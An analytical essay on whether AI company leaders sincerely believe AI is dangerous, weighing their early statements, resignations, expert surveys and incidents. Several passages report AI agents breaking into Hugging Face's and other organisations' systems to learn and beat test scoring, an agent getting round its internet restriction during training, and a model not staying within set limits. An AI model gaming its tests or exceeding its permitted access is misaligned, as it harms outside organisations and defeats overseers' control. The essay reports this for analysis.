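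In July 2017 Amodei led the small safety team at OpenAI, then a nonprofit of about 55 people. In a careers podcast interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he could see no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful AI could not destroy humanity. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the likely outcome, but said that "at the very least as a tail risk we should take it seriously". He thought the most likely outcome might even be that things would turn out fine. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke usually comes from a barbecue. He also said that he had no interest in getting rich from AI, and that AI would change the meaning of money anyway.

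So Amodei did not invent the danger to sell Claude. But Alexander is wrong that the warnings were exactly the same. In 2013 Amodei doubted the scenarios, and in 2017 he called extinction a tail risk and said he wasn't trying to slow AI down. He has since put the chance of disaster as high as 25% and asked the industry to slow down. Over the same years, he founded a company, and AI went from struggling with video games to writing most of that company's software. Either change could have made him more alarmed, and we can't tell from his early statements which one did.

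*Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blog post from the same month, reports his view that the most valuable safety research also helps solve the problems of present systems. This early view was also convenient, because someone who holds it can worry about AI and still build it for a living.

Altman gave a stronger warning in February 2015, when he called AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*. An engineered virus, he wrote, was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He explained that a superhuman AI could kill people without hating them, because almost any goal could make use of resources that people need, just as people kill bacteria without ill will when they wash their hands. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger but ignore it because the technology seemed far away. In *Machine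 intelligence, part 2*, he argued for regulation, although he thought superhuman AI was probably still decades off.

It is harder to say whether Altman had an interest by then. He proposed an AI laboratory to Musk only three months later, and Musk alleged in his 2024 lawsuit that Altman had won him over by preying on his fear of AI. If that is true, the blog post may have been part of that effort. But the post was an odd way for the head of a start-up investor to appeal to most of the people he dealt with, and most of its argument was already in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Altman recommends. He also thanked Amodei and two other participants in the 2013 conversation for reading drafts. Altman's and Amodei's early statements therefore come from the same small circle, and a listener shouldn't count them as separate discoveries of the danger.

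Leaders who reassure the public about AI risk have mostly left no statements on it from before they had a company to protect. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993, long before anyone asked him whether AI could cause human extinction, so he has had that interest the whole time he has spoken on the subject. This isn't a sign of insincerity, but his sincerity has to be judged in some other way.

### What they write in private

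Historians and scientists have had more success working out what oil and tobacco companies believed, because they could compare the companies' private documents with their public statements from the same years.

In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes published a study in *Science* of forecasts by scientists at Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil. They collected every global warming forecast they could find in the companies' internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003, and compared the forecasts with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate. On average the scientists expected warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as independent researchers did.

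The company told the public something different. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes found that about 80% of the internal documents that took a position accepted that people were warming the climate. Among the company's paid newspaper articles, 12% accepted this and 81% expressed doubt. In 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than 20 years earlier. ExxonMobil denies that its public statements contradicted what it knew.

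The tobacco companies' documents are more explicit. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in a private memorandum that nicotine is addictive and that the company therefore sold an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

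In both industries the private view was graver than the public one. If AI companies warn in order to sell, their leaders should instead sound calmer in private. Evidence from OpenAI doesn't fit that prediction. In emails, its founders discussed the danger among themselves in much the same terms as in public. Harrison Dupré's *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* also reports, from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, that Sutskever spoke to OpenAI's staff about building a bunker. He may have been partly joking, but an executive who thought the danger was a sales pitch would have had little reason to bring it up with engineers.

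Most of the founders' published emails are from 2015 to 2018, before OpenAI had a product. They are good evidence of what the founders believed then, but not of what they believe now. Altman's public statements became much more cheerful between 2023 and 2025. If his private opinion didn't, OpenAI was moving toward what Exxon did, which was to play down in public a risk it recognized in private. Outsiders would need private messages from those years to know. They would also need messages from Nvidia, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, where a memorandum admitting serious fear of AI would be the closest equivalent to Yeaman's.

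Even with every document, researchers could compare a leader's private estimate with his public one, as they did for Exxon, but could not check either against the outcome, as Supran's team did when it compared Exxon's projections with 40 years of temperatures.

### Resignations and lost equity

A large sacrifice can be better evidence of belief than words, provided that someone without that belief would be unlikely to make it. Several people have made such a sacrifice by leaving AI companies.

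Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, at the age of 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. He has since put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Resigning cost him little money, because he was past the usual retirement age and Google had paid $44 million for his small company ten years earlier. It supports his credibility more by removing a conflict of interest. He also said he partly regretted his life's work, which few scientists would do for publicity.

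Kokotajlo took a larger risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a promise never to criticise it. He refused, though he expected to lose shares worth about $2 million, most of what his family owned. After journalists revealed the practice, OpenAI dropped the threat and he kept the shares. His refusal is still just as convincing, because he expected to lose them when he made it. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars by leaving Anthropic before his shares vested.

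These departures show that some people close to the technology mean what they say. Staying, however, is very weak evidence that someone doesn't mean it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that of every 1,000 employees who believe that their company endangers humanity, 20 resign in protest and give up their shares. Of every 1,000 who don't believe it, two do the same for some other reason, such as a quarrel with a manager. Believers are then ten times as likely to resign in protest, but 980 of them stay, as do 998 of the others, so staying is almost as common among believers as among non-believers.

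Some people who left AI companies have also returned. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and started a nonprofit to work on alignment. He later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, and wrote that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", according to Axios. He seems to have been as worried outside the company as he was when he returned.

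Employees have made these sacrifices far more often than chief executives. No head of a leading AI company has resigned because he thought its work was too dangerous. Amodei did leave OpenAI in 2020, partly over safety, but Anthropic, the company he co-founded next, made him a billionaire. In January 2026 he wrote that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge makes greed a less likely explanation of what he says, but a generous person can still be wrong or insincere about AI.

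Amodei's strongest claim to have acted against his own interest dates from 2022. According to a profile in Time, Anthropic had a working version of Claude that summer but held it back because Amodei feared that releasing it would start an AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic may also have doubted that its product was ready, but a company that wanted above all to impress investors would have found it hard to wait.

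Other acts that critics and defenders mention cost the leaders too little to show much about what they believe. The stockpile that Altman described in 2016 also included antibiotics and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radiation. These would be more useful after a nuclear war or an epidemic than against a superintelligence. Very rich people prepare for disasters whether or not they expect one from AI. Zuckerberg has built an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet in Hawaii, though for years he was among the leaders who dismissed fears of AI.

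Leaders who play down AI risk can also make sacrifices for their views. When nearly all the industry's money was going into large language models, LeCun gave up a senior post at Meta to work on alternatives. He could have kept a comfortable job by saying less. His new company is worth about $3 billion, so he may be well rewarded, but he probably believes that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence. His choice is weaker evidence that he does not fear AI that reaches it.

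### Changes of message

A leader who says different things to different audiences is probably not giving every audience his full opinion. Altman has the longest record of statements to compare.

| Date | Occasion | What Altman said |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | His own blog | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence |
| June 2015 | A public talk | AI will most likely lead to the end of the world, but there will be great companies first |
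| May 2023 | Senate hearing on rules for AI | The government should license the most powerful models |
| November 2023 | Interview shortly before the board dismissed him | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" |
| September 2024 | An essay during a funding round | Nothing about extinction |
| May 2025 | Senate hearing on winning the AI race | Having to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" |
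| September 2026 | Reply to Amodei's essay | The industry needs to pace the frontier |

People should change their minds when the evidence changes, so the table doesn't by itself show that Altman was insincere. Comparing the two Senate hearings is the best way to judge whether his opinions followed the evidence or the audience. In 2023 many senators regretted failing to regulate social media and wanted to do better with AI. In 2025 the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to keep regulation light so that America would stay ahead of China. Altman told each committee roughly what it hoped to hear. Between the hearings, models became much more capable, and nobody discovered how to control a superintelligence. If he wanted licences in 2023 because he feared powerful AI, he had at least as much reason to want them in 2025.

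Altman could reply that he always feared the danger and only changed his mind about licensing, perhaps because he came to think that officials would be too slow or that China would overtake companies that had to wait for approval. The claim about rules is separate from the claim about danger, so his reversal gives listeners good reason to ignore his general support for regulation until he names a bill, but much less reason to think that he stopped believing in the danger.

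Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before an open letter he signed called for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI models. Critics concluded that he wanted others to wait while he caught up. This is plausible, because xAI had no model yet and the pause would have done it little harm. But someone who sincerely believed the letter would also have signed it, so his signature isn't evidence either way. His warnings in 2014 and his support for SB 1047 are better evidence that he was sincere.

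Huang has been more consistent than either of them, but his opinion has always suited his business, which makes consistency easier. Even he has changed what he emphasises. In a New Yorker profile of November 2023, he discussed the worry about "doomsday AIs" that learn and act by themselves, and said, "No AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop." By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both using AI for more and more of the work of improving AI, and Huang said that the industry should go as fast as it can. If he still holds to his 2023 rule, he ought to say whether those companies are following it.

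Amodei's tone has also varied with his circumstances, as his optimistic 2024 essay shows. But his estimate of the danger has mostly risen while AI has improved. This pattern would look the same whether he was responding to evidence or had gradually talked himself into his view.

### Why someone who feared AI might build it

The most common argument against these leaders' sincerity is that nobody who believed AI might kill everyone would build it. Similarly, if an engineer said a bridge had a 25% chance of collapsing and then drove his family across it, most people would assume he didn't mean it.

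An engineer who thinks a bridge is unsafe can avoid crossing it, but the head of an AI company can't escape the risk from AI just by shutting his company down. If another company builds the same system, he and his family still face the danger. His estimate of the total risk is therefore a poor guide to what he will do, which depends on how much difference he thinks his own company makes. If he puts the risk at 25% with his company in the race and 27% without it, he has a reason to stay in, however frightened he is.

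David Krueger, an academic researcher on AI safety, thinks many leaders are in this position. He told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that worries about extinction go back decades and that the idea that they are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false". He thinks the executives are desperate because they are a few years from building something that scares them and want someone to stop the race. He added that they want to make "tons of money", that some of them may exaggerate to promote their products, and that a few want AI to replace humanity, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Krueger is inferring what other people believe, but he has known the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

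A person who only wanted money would also reply that somebody else will build it. One way to test such a reason is to see whether people stop when it no longer applies. Many of the physicists who built the first atomic bombs joined the Manhattan Project because they were afraid that Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944 Joseph Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their attempt, and he left. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the work went on after Germany surrendered. Fear of a German bomb can't have been their only reason for staying, though they may have had other good ones, such as ending the war with Japan.

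A leader who gives this reply should therefore slow down if his rivals do, and should try hard to get them to, since by his own account the race forces him to take the risk. While the race lasts, the reply gives him a reason to keep up with less careful companies, but not to extend a lead over them. He should also be able to say which rival he means. OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google, Anthropic's founders were unhappy with OpenAI, and executives at both companies now talk about China. Each concern may have been reasonable, but if any competitor will do, leaders can keep giving the same reply indefinitely.

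By this standard, Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier counts in his favour, because someone using his rivals as an excuse would not want to lose that excuse. When Altman and Musk endorsed the proposal, they weakened the reply for all three men, since none could still say that the other two refused to slow down. The reply still applies to Chinese laboratories and to any American company that won't join. If the three companies could agree on limits and check each other's compliance, but carried on at full speed anyway, it would be fair to call the reply an excuse.

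Krueger thinks the reply is sincere but mistaken. He believes governments could stop the race, which the leaders think is impossible, by controlling chips and electricity, because advanced AI needs enormous amounts of both. If Krueger is right, a leader could honestly believe that AI is dangerous and that he has no choice, and be wrong about having no choice.

### The dropped pledge and the pauses

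In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had to decide how much they would give up for safety. Their decisions seem at first to conflict.

Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause developing more dangerous models if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

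Both companies then paused parts of their work. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round a restriction on its internet access during training. In response, the company paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, according to the Associated Press. The Wall Street Journal reported a few days later that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests the model did not reliably stay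 within the limits set for it.

The pauses are the better evidence of the two, because each company gave up expensive time on a large cluster of chips and let its competitors gain on it. That makes it hard to maintain that the companies care about safety only in their press releases. But the pauses are evidence of a more ordinary fear than extinction. A chief executive who agreed with Huang about the end of the world could have ordered every one of them to prevent another incident, or only to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI had reason to worry about both, since it had attacked another company's computers and attracted the attention of the Senate.

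The dropped pledge bears more directly on extinction, since the original promise was about models too dangerous to build. On the least charitable view, Anthropic made the promise when it was easy to keep and withdrew it when keeping it might become hard. This criticism has some force, because a promise to stop matters mainly when stopping would hurt the company. But a company interested only in appearances would have kept the pledge, taken the credit and found a way round it later. By withdrawing it, Anthropic made the rival argument company policy and publicly admitted that it would not stop alone if it thought others would carry on.

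Anthropic's policy gives outsiders a way to test whether its leaders believe what they say. If the company has a significant lead and lacks adequate safeguards for its next model, the policy no longer excuses it from pausing. By September many observers thought Anthropic was winning, but Anthropic will decide how large a lead is significant. The evidence so far suggests that the leaders of both companies are willing to stop for weeks after a definite failure, but neither company has stopped for longer because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

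### Believing what it pays to argue

Most of this evidence makes it likely that Amodei, Musk and many of their employees believe that AI is dangerous. Altman probably does too, though his statements about what to do about it are less credible. Nothing suggests that Huang or LeCun is lying either. But the leaders' sincerity tells us very little about whether they are right, because people readily come to believe what they benefit from saying.

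Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein described the best-known experiments on this in 1997. They and their colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before trying to negotiate a settlement, each student privately guessed what the judge had awarded. The experimenters paid a bonus for accurate guesses, so nobody had anything to gain by pretending.

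All the students read the same file. When they knew which side they were on before reading it, those representing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,600 more than those representing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap fell to about $6,900 and only 6% failed to settle. Most of the bias seems to have entered while they were reading, as they noticed and remembered the facts that helped their own side.

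What people said early is also valuable because having a side can affect how someone reads the evidence. In 2013 Amodei could consider the danger before he had a side. An engineer who starts thinking seriously about it after joining Anthropic or Nvidia already has one, as does a critic who has left to run a campaign against AI. Kokotajlo and Coxon showed great sincerity by giving up money, but they now have reputations and causes of their own, which may affect how they interpret new evidence.

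Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested in 2019 whether people deceive themselves in order to persuade others. In two experiments with 688 participants in total, people first did a difficult mental task. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Those participants became more overconfident about their results, even in their private answers. The researchers also raised some participants' confidence with partly random feedback, which made them more persuasive, so people can earn more by sincerely overrating themselves than by lying.

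That study was about people's opinions of themselves. A later one by the same two researchers and Egon Tripodi is closer to the dispute over AI. They surveyed people at international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to see both the facts and the strength of the arguments as more favourable to the side they had to defend. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and offering ten times as much money for accurate answers did not remove it. The debaters were experienced and knew their sides had been assigned by chance, whereas Amodei and Huang chose their positions and have defended them for years.

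Money can also produce sincere leaders without changing anyone's mind. *Startling differences between humans and jukeboxes* argues that incentives work mainly by selecting people. Investors and recruits prefer founders who sound convinced, which is easiest for founders who are. A laboratory that promises to build superintelligence carefully will attract people who already think superintelligence is both near and dangerous. A company that sells chips will promote people who are excited about what the chips can do. Everyone at both companies may be honest, but neither company's staff would be a fair sample of informed opinion.

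The lawsuit experiments also suggest a way to reduce the bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleague Samuel Issacharoff found that warning students about it did little good, because the students expected to see it in their opponents and not in themselves. But asking them to write down the weaknesses of their own case cut the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%. Amodei could publish the best reasons for thinking that AI is less dangerous than he says, some of which he put to Yudkowsky in 2013. Huang could do the same for the view that the chance is above zero.

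## What can be checked without relying on the leaders

Even if Amodei or Huang published the weaknesses of his own case, readers would depend on him to choose which ones. A reader who disregarded everything the heads of AI companies have said about danger, whether alarming or reassuring, would still have the opinions of researchers who work elsewhere, the results of tests by outsiders, and the arguments about what later systems could do.

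### What AI researchers think

Alexander's main evidence that worry extends well beyond the companies is the survey of 1,580 AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts has run it four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

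Each respondent answered one of three versions of a question about catastrophe. In the general version, respondents estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version covered only the next 100 years, and a third covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median answer to the general version was 10%, twice the figure for 2023.

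People often change the meaning of this result when they shorten it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI put the median view at something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". But "disempowerment" also covers a future in which everyone survives without any say in what happens. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she can't tell how much of the probability respondents put on literal extinction, but sees some evidence that it is a small part.

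Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the 25th percentile was 1% and the 75th was 25%, and reads this as a field that can't agree on anything. That is fair about the size of the risk, but about three-quarters of respondents put it at 1% or more, a level nobody would accept in an aircraft, so few of them would share Huang's confidence.

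The researchers were just as divided about the pace of development. When the organisers asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a slower one, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. On its own, this survey gives a good deal of support to Amodei's claim that AI is dangerous, but much less to his proposal to slow down.

If fear of AI came from a wish to sell it, researchers in industry should be more afraid than academics. Grace reports that in 2023 the median answer was at least 5% in both groups. The comparison is coarse and provides little evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because the most advanced laboratories publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

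Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from the main AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know something that academics don't, or they may have spent too long among people who expect the same thing. Alexander's statement that outside experts are as concerned as insiders is therefore about right for danger in general, but less accurate for rapid self-improvement, on which much of Amodei's case for pacing depends.

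### Who answers and what they are asked

The most common objection to the survey is that nine in ten of the people invited didn't reply. One researcher who ignored an invitation to the 2023 round told Scientific American that such surveys tend to attract junior people and those keen to be heard. In the same article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis".

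Self-selection can distort an answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University in which people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject answered almost the same question as AI researchers had in 2023. The attendees' median answer before the event was about 50%, compared with 5% for the researchers.

AI Impacts took several precautions against drawing responses mainly from people with strong feelings about AI risk. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and it paid people to take part. About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Grace's best evidence comes from people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about machines smarter than humans. They had no strong feelings to express, and their median answer was also 5%. Even if every researcher who ignored the 2024 invitation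 were completely unworried, around 760 people who publish at the leading venues would still put the risk at 10% or more. That is too many to call the fear an invention of chief executives, though it would not show what most researchers think.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that only 3% gave priority to existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, drew a stronger conclusion in the title of an article for a general audience, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The 3% need not contradict AI Impacts, because it comes from an open question about people's main worry. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ruining humanity may still worry more about fake videos. AI Impacts found the same ordering among its own respondents, of whom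 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern and 46% said so of a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Grace also objects that only 4% of the people O'Donovan's team approached replied, though she is defending a rival survey.

Other recent surveys used different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of an international panel. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll by the news site Cybernews, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes one by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

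| Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,489 published AI researchers, December 2024 | How likely is AI to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 51% put it at 10% or more |
| More than 4,000 AI researchers, 2024 | What worries you most? | 3% named existential risk |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | How likely is each of 24 risks to cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030? | More than 10% for 18 of the 24 |
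| 103 authors of AI papers, October 2026 | Could self-improving AI be a major risk to humanity within five years? | 64% found it somewhat or very plausible |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts, November 2026 | How likely is AI to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050? | From very low to 60–80%; some refused to estimate |

A critic and a campaigner could each accurately quote a figure here that supports their case. The 272 experts sound the most alarmed, but $100 billion is roughly the damage from one very bad hurricane.

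Small changes of wording also matter. AI Impacts asked about two events that sound almost identical. Its respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098 as the date by which every occupation could be automated. Grace mentions a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which one group's estimates of the chance of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude after its members saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". She replies that someone who means one in a million would write 0% or 1% when asked for a percentage, and would be unlikely to write 5%.

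Forecasters with a good record on other subjects provide another check on the leaders' claims. In a tournament that Karger and his colleagues ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone unusually good at predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. The superforecasters had no products to sell, and their estimate is the best outside support for leaders who say the risk is low. But they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. AI won gold in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how capable AI would become, and the superforecasters did so by more. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, nobody has a track record of forecasting human-level AI.

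### How independent the outside experts are

Experts outside the companies have interests too, and some have close ties to the companies. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Both have also funded much of the outside research on AI risk, including some of AI Impacts' work. A suspicious reader could say that people with Anthropic shares are funding the experts who confirm Anthropic's warnings.

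Grace answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so her group has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money it raises for them goes to respondents. A better answer is that the donors have also given to MIRI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would destroy most of the value of an Anthropic share, so the common funding is a reason to suspect a shared outlook more than a scheme to raise the share price.

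Ten experts who share an outlook provide less evidence than ten independent witnesses. Many of the people who study extinction from AI have read the same books, worked at the same few organisations and trained one another. METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI in August, began inside Paul Christiano's nonprofit, and Christiano now sits on OpenAI's board. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government. He puts the chance of extinction at about a half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In Svenska Dagbladet's poll, the most pessimistic answers came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg, the university where Häggström has argued for years that AI is an existential risk.

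Outsiders also have reputations to protect. Hinton's resignation removed a financial conflict, but he and Bengio are now famous for their warnings and would be embarrassed to withdraw them. LeCun has spent as long telling people not to worry. Researchers who study discrimination or surveillance get more attention and money when the public thinks those are the real dangers. Interests don't always predict opinions, however. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade works for the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, which would have less to do if nobody feared AI. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he called the arguments that AI could cause extinction "sci-fi" and said they help the laboratories recruit people with "a certain childish style of thinking".

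It is hard to find people who are both independent and well informed. The respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines are the least likely to have absorbed anyone's outlook, but their answers were also close to guesses. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea, which Altman explained in his 2015 blog post, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Reading more might worry them more, but they may also have heard enough already to decide that it would waste their time.

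In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a higher median estimate of the risk than other respondents, which counts against the theory that the fear belongs to a small circle in California and Britain. They were also less likely to reply to the survey.

### Three claims that outsiders could check

Outsiders have been able to examine some of the companies' claims about particular models and events. These claims are a better test of whether to trust the companies than their opinions about the future, which nobody can check yet.

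In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write a few paragraphs of passable prose, and released only a small version. It said that people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. Anyone who suspected OpenAI of advertising GPT-2's power would have predicted little harm once others had the model. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy, and in November OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The prediction was right, because the danger OpenAI had described did not come from GPT-2. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had called its decision an experiment in caution, and machine-written spam did become a nuisance once there were much better models.

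Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Outside testing showed that Anthropic had not made the capability up. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no models to sell, ran the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in a later round. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and the result doesn't establish what criminals would have done with the model or whether Anthropic had to restrict it so tightly.

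The third claim concerned the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Thickstun called OpenAI's disclosure part of a publicity campaign. If he was right, we would expect an investigation to find that OpenAI had exaggerated its agents' abilities, or at least to reflect well on the company. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to beat it. Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article adds that OpenAI's researchers had not known the break-in was happening, and that OpenAI and METR described gaps in the company's testing procedures.

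The attack was therefore real, and the details embarrassed OpenAI. The company also had little control over the timing, because Hugging Face had reported the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. The investigation can't show why OpenAI published so much afterwards. Even though the story was true, OpenAI may have published the details for publicity, hoping to look both powerful and candid.

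OpenAI wanted attention and investment in both 2019 and 2026. A reader who judged by motive alone would have treated its claims about GPT-2 and Hugging Face the same way and been wrong about one of them. Three cases are too few to show how often companies exaggerate, especially since these became famous partly because people argued about them. But in each case, readers learned far more from the outcome than they would have from further argument about the company's motives.

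### Why the largest claims rest on argument

None of these checks measured the chance of human extinction, and no test of an existing model could. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a simulated network today, but they can't test a machine that nobody has built or repeat the next ten years to see how often disaster occurs. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but isn't based on data. She is right that the figure isn't a measurement, though it may still be an honest summary of how strong he finds the arguments.

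A rough version of the argument for extinction has four steps: companies will build AI that is far more capable than people, it will pursue goals that conflict with ours, people will fail to stop or correct it, and the result will be permanent catastrophe. Suppose that a reader gives the first step a probability of 80%, and each of the others 50% if the steps before it have happened. Her estimate of the whole is

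0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%

Tests and incidents provide evidence about some of these steps. After reading about the 700 agents, she might think it more likely that advanced AI will pursue goals nobody gave it, and raise the second figure to 80%, which would bring the total to 16%. Someone who agreed with her on everything else, but thought there was only a 5% chance that a loss of control would end in permanent catastrophe, would get a total of 1.6%. That tenfold difference comes from a step that no test has covered.

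People who warn about AI risk also have the most trouble being specific about that last step. Coxon wrote in September that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to CityNews. Researchers at the RAND Corporation have worked through a few scenarios and concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. They added that this might change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch or if AI gained access without permission. In their scenario for an engineered disease, people still plan the attack and carry it out. Reasoning of this kind is public, so readers can check it for weaknesses without knowing who paid for it.

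Even the reasoning about AI that improves itself is at an early stage. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) thinks recent progress in programming, mathematics and research has made the idea plausible, but argues that there are still no clear frameworks for thinking about how it would turn out. The lack of such frameworks should concern Huang as much as Amodei.

Evidence about present systems also supports less than reassuring leaders sometimes claim. OpenAI contained its agents in July, and nobody died. But a new international scientific panel on AI concluded, in a brief on the incident published on 21 September, that stopping this attack gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) endorses that conclusion.

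### Who gets to look

How much the public has to rely on a leader's word depends on what outsiders can see. Once OpenAI released GPT-2, anyone with a good computer could find out what it did. Only the organisations Anthropic chose and a government institute could test Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. METR and Redwood could reconstruct the July attack only because OpenAI asked them to. Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up the work of building its successors is harder still to check, because the evidence is the daily work of Anthropic's staff and models.

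In addition, the most worrying events now happen inside the companies. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so an inspector who examined only the products on sale could not have noticed the attack. People who can't see such tests have little evidence besides their own judgment of whether Altman would exaggerate.

Amodei's offer in September would change this if Anthropic carried it out fully. He committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. They could then read the results of failed tests, watch a model's behaviour during training, and check whether a public report left out something worse. Altman promised to match the offer.

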